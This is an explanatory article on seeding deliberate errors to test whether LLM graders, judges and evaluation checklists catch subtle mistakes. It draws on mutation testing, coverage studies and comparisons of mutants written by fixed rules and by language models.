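# Seeding errors to test whether LLM evaluation suites catch subtle mistakes

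## Mutation testing and how it carries over to LLM evaluation

Error seeding checks whether an evaluation can tell good work from slightly faulty work. Someone deliberately puts a mistake into an output known to be good, then runs the evaluation on both versions. The method comes from software engineering, where programmers have used it since the 1970s to find out how many mistakes their tests would catch. In the evaluation of large language models (LLMs), the output may be an answer, a piece of code or the record of an agent's actions.

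Suppose one answer correctly dates an event to 1987, and a copy changes only the date, to 1887. If a grader gives both full marks, its score for the first answer carries no information about whether the date is right. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports this test on 74 answers with altered numbers. GPT-4-Turbo, asked for a score and an explanation, gave 44 of them the same score as the originals. GPT-4-Turbo is an old model now, and the count is no guide to today's graders, but the test is still used. *BabelJudge* (2026), a reliability test for LLM graders in several languages, includes corrupted numbers as one of its five kinds of edit.

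The wrong date is a near-miss error, meaning a real error in an output that is otherwise correct, fluent and complete. It is also a seeded error, because someone put it there deliberately and so knows where it is.

An evaluation suite is a set of tasks together with the graders that decide whether a model's outputs are good. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. A grader can be a person, a language model (called an LLM judge), or code, such as a unit test that runs a program and compares the result with the expected one. LLM judges often score outputs against a list of criteria, usually weighted, which many papers call a rubric.

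The usual way to validate a judge is to compare its scores with human ratings on ordinary outputs. High agreement is useful, but it is weak evidence that a judge catches near-miss errors, because rare errors have little effect on the agreement rate. If 10 of 200 outputs contain such an error, a judge can pass all 10 and still reach 95% agreement by matching careful human raters on the other 190.

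An LLM judge can also agree with human graders on the wrong qualities. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded answers written by several models for a Polish legal qualifying exam. Its marks for style and language were close to the human examiners', but its marks for legal substance differed sharply. It overlooked many of the weaknesses the examiners listed, even though it had been given the correct legal analysis.

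An evaluation suite may rank models tolerably well by average score and still be poor at picking out the answer with the flaw. For *LegalScope* (2026), two practising Chinese lawyers scored answers to real cases without seeing the automatic scores. The automatic scores correlated with the lawyers' at 0.703 when averaged over each model's answers, but at 0.312 for individual answers.

Human ratings are not a fixed standard either. In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) studied judges of class diagrams, drawings of the main concepts in a software system and the relations between them. Their annotators, all with relevant training, initially agreed on how to label only 65% of the judges' criticisms. Delcourt and colleagues call human agreement alone an incomplete criterion, and use seeded errors because whoever seeds an error knows what is wrong.

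### Origins in software testing

Gerald Weinberg described seeding bugs in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971), borrowing the idea from radar surveillance. Radar operators watched for very rare events for eight hours at a stretch, so the system inserted artificial ones, which kept them alert. Because the artificial events were known, the system could also estimate how well each operator was doing. Weinberg proposed a similar system for overconfident programmers that would insert random errors into a program, keep a hidden record of them, and count how many the programmer found. Others soon used such counts to estimate how many real errors remained.

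Mutation testing takes the method Weinberg used to measure people and applies it to a test suite. According to Offutt and Untch's *Mutation 2000*, it began with a term paper Richard Lipton wrote for a class in 1971, and later researchers cite DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward's *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978) as its starting point. Industry was slow to adopt it, partly because it takes a lot of computing. Even a small piece of software yields many altered versions, and each has to run against the tests.

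### The basic terms, on a three-line function

Suppose a library charges a fee of 5 once a book is more than 30 days late:

```
def late_fee(days):
    if days > 30: return 5
    return 0
```

The test suite has two tests, which check that a book 10 days late costs 0 and a book 45 days late costs 5. The function passes both.

Changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" produces an altered copy of the code, called a mutant. The reusable rule behind the change ("replace one comparison with another") is a mutation operator. The mutant is wrong for a book exactly 30 days late. Neither test covers that case, so both still pass and the mutant is called a survivor. A third test, expecting a fee of 0 at 30 days, would fail on the mutant and so detect it, or "kill" it, as software engineers say.

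Here is the same mutant with three others, run against the original two tests:

| Change | Fee at 10 days (should be 0) | Fee at 45 days (should be 5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `>=` | 0 | 5 | survivor |
| `>` becomes `<` | 5 | 0 | detected |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | 1 | 5 | detected |
| `> 30` becomes `>= 31` | 0 | 5 | equivalent |

The last change makes no difference as long as days are whole numbers. It is an equivalent mutant: different in form, but as correct as the original, so no sound test should reject it. The mutation score, or detection rate, leaves such mutants out:

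detection rate = detected mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants) = 2 ÷ (4 − 1) = 67%

Counting the equivalent mutant would have given a rate of 50%, even though the tests were right to pass it. Adding the 30-day test raises the rate to 100%, but that figure applies only to these mutants.

The correction is harder to make in practice than in a three-line example. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, works through a program that converts line endings, where seven tests detect one mutant out of four. The score is 25%, or 33% after excluding a surviving mutant that is equivalent to the original program. No general procedure can settle which mutants are equivalent, so a tester may count an equivalent mutant as a miss or exclude one that the tests should have caught.

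### Two assumptions

Changing one symbol at a time looks like a poor imitation of the mistakes people make. Two assumptions are meant to justify using such small changes in place of real mistakes.

One is the competent programmer hypothesis. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) gives a version in which a competent programmer who understands the task writes a program that is either correct or "close" to a correct one. If so, tests that rule out all the close alternatives leave little room for error.

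The other is the coupling effect, which means that tests that catch simple faults also catch most complex ones. The reasoning is that a complex change amounts to several small ones, so a test that exposes one of them should expose the whole change unless the others mask it. Budd and colleagues proved a version for decision tables, which are small programs that check a list of yes/no conditions and carry out the matching actions. Each of their mutants changes a single "don't care" entry to yes or no. Tests that detect all of these mutants also distinguish the program from every other consistent table with the same conditions and actions. The proof requires, among other things, that no two rules lead to the same set of actions. Without that condition the result can fail. Budd and colleagues show two tables that behave differently but agree on eight tests that detect every mutant of the first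 table. For ordinary programs, Offutt and Untch date the first empirical support for the coupling effect to 1992.

The competent programmer hypothesis, that faulty programs are a small edit away from correct ones, only partly carries over to LLM outputs. Some wrong answers are that close to right ones, such as those with a wrong date or a dropped "not". But a fluent answer can also be wrong throughout, as were most of the failures on real cases in *LegalScope*. Those answers cited plausible rules in good prose, but their conclusions relied on an over-broad rule, omitted a condition or assumed facts that the question never gave. Correcting such an answer may mean rewriting the conclusion and whatever depends on it. Single-word edits do not produce errors like these, so a suite could detect every such edit and remain untested on conceptual mistakes.

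For LLM evaluation, the coupling effect would mean that a judge which notices one wrong figure will also notice deeper errors. This is the shakier of the two assumptions. When a program runs, a fault carries forward until some output differs. A judge only reads the answer. It may notice one altered figure because the figure clashes with the sentences around it, but an answer built consistently on a false premise contains no such clash.

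Detection varies widely even among simple errors. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) seeded single faults into the runs of a scripted customer-support agent. A judge told to check each step flagged every fault of four types, including a refund issued without an eligibility check, and flagged none of 100 clean runs. The same judge did badly on invented promises added to the agent's final reply. It caught one of the four promises every time, but caught the other three in only one of 42 faults. Delcourt and colleagues found a similar spread across their class diagrams, where judges detected 97.8% of attributes taken from an unrelated domain but only 62.3% of missing attributes.

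*Fault-Based Testing* holds that seeding can still help testers who accept neither assumption, as long as they remember how much any conclusion depends on the choice of faults.

### What corresponds to what

| Testing software | Evaluating LLM outputs |
|---|---|
| program | a good output for a task |
| test suite | the graders, with their answer keys, instructions or checklists |
| a test fails | the output loses marks |
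| operator: replace `>` with `>=` | operator: move a date by a century |
| survivor | a faulty output that keeps its marks |
| equivalent mutant | a changed output that is as correct as before |

This audit reverses the usual evaluation by using outputs to test the graders. Delcourt and colleagues apply the scheme to LLM judges, and *Mubric* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to checklists. As in software testing, a seeded error that survives points to something specific that the judge or checklist failed to check.

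In LLM evaluation, as in mutation testing, a test can detect a seeded error only if the error affects something the test examines. In Mohammadi's experiment, four of the six fault types left the agent's final reply byte-for-byte identical, so a judge that saw only the customer's request and that reply could not detect them. Before blaming a grader for missing an error, an auditor should check that the error was in what the grader read.

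The parallel breaks down in three places, and each makes an audit of LLM graders harder than an audit of unit tests.

In the process that Offutt and Untch describe, the tester first confirms that the original program gives the right output on every test, so a later failure points to the mutation. An LLM judge is noisy, so it may score the same text differently on two occasions or mark down text with nothing wrong in it. Mohammadi's reply-only judge could not see four of the fault types, yet it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in each. It flagged the clean originals just as often, so it was not detecting these faults. A smaller judge flagged 99% of the faulty runs and every clean one. Because a judge that flags everything will score well on seeded errors alone, a detection rate needs a false alarm rate beside it, which is the share of harmless edits (deliberate changes that preserve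 correctness) that the suite penalises. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) includes both seeded errors and harmless edits, rewriting some responses so that they clearly violate the criteria and paraphrasing others without changing their meaning. In the class-diagram study, GPT-5-mini detected 86.6% of the seeded defects, but only 35.5% of its criticisms of unaltered diagrams were valid.

A unit test passes or fails, but a judge may deduct only one mark out of ten, so the auditor has to decide in advance how large a drop counts as detection. Anthropic distinguishes scoring in which the combined marks must reach a threshold from scoring in which every grader must pass, and the choice can decide whether an error counts. With ten equally weighted criteria and a pass mark of 80%, an output that fails one criterion still passes with 90%. A judge may also name an error in its explanation without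 lowering the score, in which case the mutant counts as a survivor. Doddapaneni and colleagues observed this, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes two student solutions in mathematics that a judge over-scored after identifying the key mistake.

A compiler rejects a mutant that is not legal code, and running the others can show that their behaviour has changed. There is no equivalent check for an essay or a legal opinion, so someone has to decide whether a change introduced an error. Replacing "large" with "considerable" is probably harmless, but replacing "may" with "must" in a summary of a contract is probably not. Doddapaneni and colleagues had 17 graduate students compare altered answers with the originals. Delcourt and colleagues inspected 79 difficult mutants by hand and confirmed 69 as real defects; the other ten were borderline.

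The original needs checking too. During preparation of the textbook chapter's line-ending example, the tests could not distinguish one mutant from the original program because both failed in the same way. The original had a real fault, though one author had been using it regularly and believed it was correct. This is a larger worry when the originals are LLM outputs, and an edit to a faulty original may even repair it. Delcourt and colleagues point out that if a diagram already contains a superfluous class, an operator that deletes that class removes a defect.

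## What coverage metrics show and what they miss

Before seeding any errors, an auditor can check how much the suite covers of what it should judge. Programmers measure this as coverage, the share of a program that runs during its tests. Measuring coverage takes less work than seeding errors because it needs only a single run of the test suite.

Statement coverage is the share of a program's executable statements that the tests run. Branch coverage, which some papers call decision coverage, is the share of the possible outcomes of its decisions, so an `if` counts twice, once for true and once for false. The library's fee function, written slightly differently, shows how the two can differ:

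```
def late_fee(days):
    fee = 0
    if days > 30: fee = 5
    return fee
```

A call with 45 days runs every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. The condition never comes out false, though, so branch coverage is only 50%. A second call with 10 days brings both to 100%. This test makes both calls:

```
def test_late_fee():
    late_fee(10)
    late_fee(45)
```

The test has full coverage but doesn't check the returned fee, so it fails only if the function crashes. A programmer could raise the fee to 500 or reverse the comparison and the test would still pass. The original two tests, which compared the fees with 0 and 5, also had full coverage but missed the mutant that charges for a book exactly 30 days late.

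### Coverage and fault detection in human-written tests

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested how closely coverage tracks the share of mutants a test suite detects. They used five large Java systems, the biggest with 724,000 lines of code, and drew random subsets of the tests each system's developers had written. They drew 1,000 subsets at each of several sizes, from 3 tests up to 3,000 where a system had enough, for 31,000 in all. They measured both quantities for each subset and compared them using Kendall's τ, a correlation based only on how well two rankings match (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation).

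Across test subsets of all sizes, statement coverage correlated closely with the share of mutants detected, with a τ between 0.81 and 0.95 depending on the system. But a larger subset runs more code and detects more mutants simply because it has more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only subsets of the same size, the correlation always fell. For Joda Time, a date library, it fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still high enough to be useful.

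They also scored each subset on only the mutants in code it ran, which measures how thoroughly the tests check the code they reach. Among subsets of the same size, this score generally had a low correlation with coverage. In one system, the database HSQLDB, the correlation was negative (−0.35) even when subsets of different sizes were compared together, because the subsets with more coverage ran a lot of extra code and detected few of the mutants in it.

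Stricter kinds of coverage did not help. Modified condition coverage also accounts for the separate conditions inside each decision and resembles a standard US aviation rules require for the most critical aircraft software, but it ranked the subsets almost exactly as statement coverage did.

One limitation of the study is that Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed any mutant the full developer suite missed was equivalent, which removed up to 35% of the mutants in a system. Some of those mutants probably introduced faults that the developers' tests could not catch. The results also concern mutants rather than real bugs, and how well mutants represent real bugs is a separate question.

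### The dispute over suite size

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria*, object to holding suite size constant. Developers write tests to exercise a feature, expose a defect or reach code that no test has run, and the suite's size results from those goals rather than being chosen in advance. If aiming for coverage leads to more tests, and more tests detect more faults, then holding size constant removes some of the effect under study. A drop in correlation fits this explanation as well as it fits the one in which size explains everything. The number of tests is also an unreliable measure of suite size, because a programmer can put ten checks in one test or spread them over ten.

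Their other objection is statistical, and applies to studies of individual real faults. A suite either detects a given fault or does not, and the correlation between a yes/no outcome and a continuous measure such as mutation score cannot reach 1. If the measure follows a normal distribution and a share *p* of the suites detect the fault, the highest possible correlation is

r_max = exp(−z²/2) ÷ √(2π · p · (1 − p))

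where *z* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *p*. The ceiling is 0.80 when half the suites detect the fault, and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do.

Fixing the suite size tends to push *p* towards 0 or 1. For one fault in the Closure compiler, 23 of the 6,068 available tests detect it. A random tenth of those tests includes at least one of the 23 with a probability of about 0.91 (1 − 0.9²³), so the ceiling on the correlation is 0.56, and the usual labels would class even a perfect relationship as moderate. At that suite size, 15% of the 231 real faults in the study had a ceiling below 0.1. For another fault, which only one test detected, the correlation with mutation score was higher at fixed sizes (0.57 to 0.70) than with sizes mixed (0.39), which should not happen if size explained the whole relationship.

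The ceiling does not undermine the 2014 result, because Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the percentage of mutants detected rather than a yes-or-no result. The objection about what it means to hold suite size constant does apply to their study.

For their own comparison, Chen and colleagues built suites the way a developer aiming for coverage might. For each of the 231 faults, they picked tests at random, kept each one only if it raised coverage, and at every step compared the suite with the same number of randomly chosen tests. The suites built for coverage were more likely to detect the fault. Until there was no more code to cover, they also did at least as well as suites built to detect more mutants.

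After that point, coverage could not guide the choice of further tests, but undetected mutants still could. When Chen and colleagues cut suites down to the tests needed for full coverage, the suites often could no longer detect the fault, while most suites cut down on the basis of mutants still could. Coverage is therefore a reasonable guide to which test to add next, but a poor one to whether a finished suite is good enough.

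### Tests written by language models

Language models now write many test suites, usually by reading the code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, repeated the earlier studies on such suites. They had 11 LLMs write one suite for the buggy version and one for the fixed version of each of 318 Java methods with known bugs. Two of the LLMs did this both with and without reasoning, which brought the total to 8,268 suites. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, are now old. A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one.

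These are the correlations for tests that the models wrote from the fixed code:

| | Within one model | Across models | Across models, with 3 / 5 / 10 tests per suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage and mutation score | mostly below 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.53 / 0.70 / 0.78 |
| Branch coverage and real bugs detected | mostly below 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.68 / 0.86 / 0.86 |
| Mutation score and real bugs detected | below 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.70 / 0.70 / 0.83 |

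In the "within one model" column, Zhao and colleagues compared random batches of 100 suites by the same model. In the other two columns, each model contributes one data point, its average over all its suites. Models whose tests cover more branches also tend to detect more bugs, and fixing the number of tests changes this only a little. But coverage is almost no help in predicting which of two batches by the same model detects more bugs, even when the number of tests is fixed. Auditing a single suite is more like comparing batches by one model than comparing different models.

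The high correlations come from 13 data points and use branch coverage averaged method by method. Statement coverage correlates with bugs detected at 0.62 across models. Pooling the branches of all methods into one total gives a correlation of 0.54, and correlations between 0.18 and 0.35 at the fixed sizes, none of which is statistically significant.

Unlike Inozemtseva and Holmes, Zhao and colleagues found that suite size mattered little. They say this is because a model writes roughly as many tests as a method needs, whereas the earlier studies drew tests from a pool for a whole project, where each extra test almost automatically reaches more code.

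When the models worked from the buggy code, coverage correlated weakly with bugs detected in every analysis. One of the bugs shows why. A method for comparing text should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" even if Java stores the two in different types. The buggy version returned false for mixed types, and a model that read it wrote a test expecting false. The test runs the faulty line, adds to coverage, and passes because of the bug. Mutation scores do not help either, because the tests must first pass on the original, buggy code, which rules out any test that exposes the bug.

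A coverage average can also leave out the worst suites. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports nearly 100% line coverage for DeepSeek's tests, but that figure excludes the 75% to 93% of classes whose suites did not run.

### Running code and checking it

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, distinguish triggering a fault from detecting it, a difference that a coverage figure doesn't show. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program produce a different output from a correct program. It detects the fault only if that output also fails the comparison with the test's expected value.

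In one study, five LLMs wrote programs for tasks from four coding benchmarks, and LLMs also wrote the tests. The study excluded faults that almost any test would reveal and kept the hardest remaining one for each task, 6,066 in all. Suites with the highest statement coverage the available tests allowed triggered 32.9% of these faults, and suites with the highest branch coverage triggered 38.9%, but both kinds of suite detected only 1% to 2%. Suites chosen to detect as many mutants as possible did no better.

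Choosing hard faults lowers both figures, but the gap between them comes from wrong expected values, since a test with the right expected value detects every fault it triggers. Much as in the text-comparison example, the models had read faulty code and used its behaviour as the expected values. Giving the models the task description instead of the code improved detection by only about 6.6% on average.

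In *Mind the Gap*, Jain, Kalburgi and colleagues (2023) subtract the mutation score from coverage and call the result the oracle gap. An oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right. In 45 Java projects, files with low coverage nearly always had low mutation scores, since tests cannot detect a change in code they never run. Mutation scores varied widely among files with high coverage.

Jain and colleagues then examined 26 files with coverage above 80% and mutation scores below 20%. In 12 of them, the tests clearly lacked several checks and missed obvious defects. In another 7, the tests lacked one kind of check. The remaining 7 had no real problem, because the undetected mutants only changed things like log messages. A large gap between coverage and mutation score is therefore a good reason to look at a file, but it doesn't prove the file's tests are weak.

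Coverage and mutant detection can rank projects in opposite orders. Bitcoin Core's tests cover 98.7% of the statements in the file that verifies transactions and detect about 76% of its mutants. The tests for similar code in Algorand, another cryptocurrency, cover less (90%) but detect 99.7%. Bitcoin Core also uses fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Fuzzing reached about as much of the file as the ordinary tests but detected under 12% of the mutants. Jain and colleagues still see value in fuzzing because it detected two mutants that the ordinary tests missed and it finds subtle bugs that human-designed tests rarely catch. They suggest giving it stronger checks, since reaching more code would help little.

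Some tests compare the output with an expected value and still cannot fail. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, describes one in an air traffic control simulator. Aircraft waiting to land fly an oval whose width should be twice their turning radius. The test passed if the measured width was within 6% of the expected width, but it calculated the expected width by calling the simulator's own turning-radius function at the aircraft's actual speed. One mutant lowered that speed from 230 to 200 knots, which shrank both widths by 24%, so the test passed. If a fault multiplies the measurement *m* and the expectation *e* by the same factor *k*, then *km/ke* = *m/e*, and no input will expose it.

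Canedo changed the tests to calculate their expected values from published procedures, without adding any checks. This raised detection from 12 of 46 mutants to 21. In another part of the simulator, making a sound test read its expected value from the code under test cut detection from 18 of 19 mutants to 14.

These numbers come from one system with one author, and eight of the nine extra mutants are versions of one symptom, a wrong holding speed. Borrowing a value from the code also did not always do harm, since two of the six cases that Canedo repaired accounted for 11 of the 12 mutants gained. Still, the checks had the same coverage before and after the repair, so a coverage report would not have revealed the problem. An LLM evaluation can have the same defect, for example if its reference answers come from the model under test and repeat that model's mistakes.

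### Counterparts for LLM evaluation

An essay or a contract summary has no statements to execute, but an auditor can still ask what share of the relevant things a suite reaches. Suppose a company evaluates a model that summarises contracts:

| Measure | Example | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of task types sampled | The company handles leases, loans, employment and supply contracts; the tasks include the first three | 3 of 4 (75%) |
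| Share of requirements with a checklist item | A summary must give the parties, term, fee, notice period and governing law; the checklist omits governing law | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Share of known error classes with an item able to catch them | The model is known for wrong figures, dropped negations, invented clauses and swapped parties; the items could catch the last two | 2 of 4 (50%) |

The second and third measures can differ because a checklist can have an item for a requirement and still miss errors in it, just as a test can run code without checking the result. If the item reads "states the notice period", a summary that gives 90 days instead of 30 satisfies it. Error-class coverage is more demanding because it counts an item only if the item could catch the error. Whether it could is a matter of opinion until someone seeds such an error and runs the suite.

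All three also depend on a list that somebody has to write, whereas a tool can count the statements in a program. If the list leaves out a requirement because nobody thought of it, a checklist can reach 100% coverage and still miss that requirement.

There is much less evidence on these measures than on coverage measures for code. Requirement coverage is already used in writing checklists. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to split the task prompt into single requirements, mark each as covered, partly covered or uncovered by a draft checklist, and write items to fill the gaps. In another step, which is close to error-class coverage, a model writes deliberately weak answers that the draft may overlook, a second model lists their defects, and any relevant defect without an item gets one. Tkachenko and colleagues judged the finished checklists by whether they ranked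 answers as expert-written checklists or human preferences did. Neither comparison measures how many errors a checklist catches.

*The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) likewise measures the share of reference criteria that a checklist includes, using automatically written checklists on four merger and acquisition tasks. The models proposed candidate items covering most of the reference criteria, but many of these were left out of the short final list. An auditor who finds a requirement that no checklist item covers should therefore look through the discarded candidates before writing a new item.

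One study does measure error detection, though it varies the number of checklist items and not the share of requirements they cover. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) gave judges generic checklists of different lengths and compared their verdicts with human labels. These are the results on RAGTruth, a set of answers written from source passages, some of which contain unsupported statements:

| | Sound answers passed | Flawed answers caught |
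|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 items | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 items | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 items | 41.2% | 95.0% |

A ten-item checklist caught about 7 percentage points more of the flawed answers than no checklist did, but it halved the share of sound answers that passed. The items penalised answers for combining information from several passages, which the task required and the human annotators accepted. The same trade-off appeared in milder form on SummEdits, a set of summaries. Adding items to raise coverage can therefore make a suite worse overall.

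Checklist items can make an LLM judge less accurate. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a case in which naively generated checklists cut the accuracy of GPT-4o, now an old model, from 55.6% to 42.9% on JudgeBench, a benchmark for LLM judges.

Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured coverage as the share of checklist items that an output addresses. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), models in that study covered over two-thirds of the items on expert checklists on average, but the best model scored only 33.4 out of 100 for accuracy on the task. The two measures correlated only weakly. This shows that an output can address most of the items and still be wrong, though it does not test whether a checklist covers the right requirements.

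Even a well-written item works only if the judge applies it correctly. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples of judges marking unmet items as satisfied. One item required a coding agent to merge similar tests into a single parameterised test. GPT-5.4, as the judge, detected that the agent had merged some tests but missed the repetitive ones that remained, and marked the item as satisfied. A coverage metric that counts items would still count this one as covered.

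None of these studies tests whether a suite detects more errors when it samples more task types or has items for more error classes. For now, an auditor can use both measures to find omissions, but has no basis for treating a high figure on either as a sign of quality.

Low coverage is enough to show that a suite has a gap. If no task involves a supply contract, the suite cannot detect a mistake that the model makes only in supply contracts, just as a test cannot detect a fault in a line it never runs. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using code coverage to find the under-tested parts of a program, not as a target, and the same rule suits LLM evaluation. High coverage does not show that a suite has no gaps, so even when the contract checklist has an item for every requirement, the auditor still has to change 30 days to 90 and see whether the summary loses marks.

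## Writing plausible errors to seed

Writing one error, such as changing 30 days to 90 in a contract summary, takes a few seconds, but a full audit may need hundreds. How to interpret the audit's result depends on what the error writers altered, where they got their ideas, and whether they had seen the grader.

### Altering the output, the reference solution or the system

Altering a finished output tests only the grader, since the task stays the same. Delcourt and colleagues altered class diagrams this way. Each of their operators also produced a short description of the defect, such as "the class Library is missing", to compare with the judge's criticisms.

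An agent's output includes the steps it took, and changing one step can affect the later ones. Mohammadi edited a single tool call in a correct run, then replayed all the calls against a fresh copy of the simulated support desk. If the edited call looks up a product code that does not exist, the lookup fails during the replay and produces the error message, so nobody has to make one up.

In a coding task, the auditor can put a bug in the reference solution, the correct program supplied with the task. If the unit tests still pass, a model's program with the same bug would pass too. This is usually the easiest kind of audit to run, because it needs no LLM judge and most unit tests give the same result every time.

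Neither method tests whether the suite has the right tasks. Editing summaries of leases will never reveal that the suite has no supply contracts. To learn whether a whole suite would notice a product getting worse, an auditor can damage the product and rerun everything. *muteval*, an open-source Python tool, automates this with 22 operators, including these:

| Part of the system | Operator | What it does |
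|---|---|---|
| Prompt | `flip_negation` | turns "don't" into "do" |
| Prompt | `drop_instruction_lines` | deletes an instruction |
| Prompt | `weaken_numeric_threshold` | loosens a numerical limit |
| Retrieved documents | `drop_context_doc` | removes a document |
| Tools | `corrupt_tool_output` | garbles what a tool returns |
| Model | `downgrade_model` | switches to a weaker model |

*muteval* first runs the suite on the undamaged system and gives no score if the system fails. It then damages the system in one way at a time and reruns the suite on each version. Two of its 22 operators make harmless edits, paraphrasing or reordering instructions. The tool reports the results of these edits but leaves them out of the score.

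The project's documentation shows a run on a question-answering system. The prompt tells the model to answer only from the documents it receives, and to say it doesn't know if the answer isn't there. The suite detected 7 of 21 mutants (33%). One mutant it missed lacked the instruction to use only the documents, and in another "say you don't know" had become "say you do know". The suite checked the answers but didn't check whether the model said it didn't know when the documents lacked the answer.

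The 33% is hard to interpret because a worse prompt does not always produce a worse answer. For 11 of the 21 mutants, the output did not change, so the graders had nothing to detect. *muteval* also reports a score that excludes these mutants, which is 7 out of 10, or 70% (95% confidence interval 40% to 89%). But an unchanged output can also point to a gap in the tasks. If every test question has an answer in the documents, the model never needs to say it doesn't know, so deleting the rule that tells it to do so has no effect. An auditor who looks only at the second score would miss this gap.

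Damaging the system is also a poor way to produce near-miss errors. An auditor who damages a prompt can't choose which mistakes the model makes, and someone still has to decide whether the new answer is worse or just different. Editing an answer directly lets the auditor choose the error and know where it is.

*muteval* is a small project, described in its own documentation as early, and the evidence for its score comes from its own experiment. In each of four example systems, the score rose from 0% for a suite with no checks to 100% for a suite with complete checks. The 0% was guaranteed, because a suite with no checks cannot fail anything. The experiment does not show whether the score predicts which real regressions a suite would miss.

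### Where the errors come from

People who know a task can list the ways answers to it go wrong. Doddapaneni and colleagues used 22 categories written by graduate students familiar with typical LLM mistakes, and Delcourt and colleagues wrote 11 operators for class diagrams. Such a list makes clear what the audit counts as an error, but the score depends heavily on the mix of error types.

The easiest class-diagram errors to catch were the two kinds that add something from an unrelated domain, so an audit made up mostly of these would make the judges look better than they are. Delcourt and colleagues suggest reporting these easy mutants separately as a basic check, or leaving them out of repeated runs.

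A ready-made list may also miss what matters in a particular text. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, objects that predefined error types can leave a paper's main argument untouched. Its method has an LLM write one error to undermine each of the paper's essential claims. The error must be a conceptual flaw, fit the surrounding text and be detectable from the text alone. GPT-5 wrote 9,154 such errors for 623 papers.

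Plausible errors can also come from mistakes that models have already made. Yang and colleagues took 1,000 tasks, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and had an LLM list what was wrong with the rejected one. The LLM then grouped similar defects and turned each group into a reusable operator, giving 201 in total. Each operator has a condition for when it applies and an instruction for introducing the defect.

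Yang and colleagues compared these operators with ones that an LLM invented for each new task. They used the resulting errors to revise checklists, then measured how often a judge using the checklists picked the preferred of two answers. Accuracy rose from 47.9% with unrevised checklists to 51.8% after revision with the mined operators, but fell to 44.2% after revision with the invented ones. This evidence is indirect, since it measures the checklists rather than how realistic the errors are, and it comes from one small judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But it suggests that an LLM asked to invent errors for each task may miss the ones that matter.

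A program can also seed errors in code by fixed rules, such as replacing one comparison with another. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) applied four rules to 134 accepted contest programs: narrowing a number type, shifting a boundary, shortening a loop and flipping an arithmetic operation. Each rule changes only the first suitable place, so a person can check every mutant by comparing one line with the original. The rules are repeatable and take little effort to apply, but none suited every program, and each produced between 71 and 97 mutants.

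### Mutants written by rules and by language models

The largest comparison of rules and LLMs, *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used 851 real Java bugs, each with a corrected program and at least one test that exposed the bug. Each tool wrote mutants of the corrected program. It got credit for a bug if the tests that exposed the bug also detected at least one of the tool's mutants. This measure, called the real-bug detection rate, shows how often a tool produces a mutant that fails in the same way as the real bug.

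LLM-based tools averaged about 76% and traditional tools about 44%, which Wang and colleagues report as a 1.75-fold improvement. That ratio overstates the difference between typical tools because the averages give more weight to tools that produced more mutants, and PIT, the weakest of the four traditional tools, produced 83% of the traditional mutants. Weighting every tool equally gives averages of about 74% and 58%, a 1.3-fold improvement.

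The individual results are more informative:

| Tool | Mutants | Real-bug detection | Mutants that compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIT (rules) | 340,728 | 40.1% | 100% |
| Major (rules) | 20,831 | 66.9% | 97% |
| StarChat, a 16-billion-parameter LLM | 28,058 | 38.5% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31,945 | 89.9% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33,596 | 91.1% | 77.6% |

The three LLMs in the table used the same prompt, which Wang and colleagues wrote. The best LLM did much better than the better set of rules, but the weakest LLM did worse than both sets. PIT's result also shows that generating many mutants doesn't make up for a lack of variety. Almost 70% of Major's mutants made the smallest possible change to the structure of the code, while fewer than half of DeepSeek-V3's did.

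Many of the bugs are old and public, so the LLMs may have seen them in training. To check for this, Wang and colleagues included 246 bugs from programming contests held in 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended. GPT-4o's mutants matched 208 of these bugs and Major's matched 138, so memorization does not explain GPT-4o's advantage.

LLM-written mutants need more cleaning up than rule-based ones. About a third of the mutants from the LLM-based tools failed to compile, 9.4% were duplicates and an estimated 4.7% were equivalent to the original. For the two rule-based tools, the corresponding figures were 0.1%, zero and 1.1%. The LLMs in this study are old, and newer ones probably produce fewer unusable mutants.

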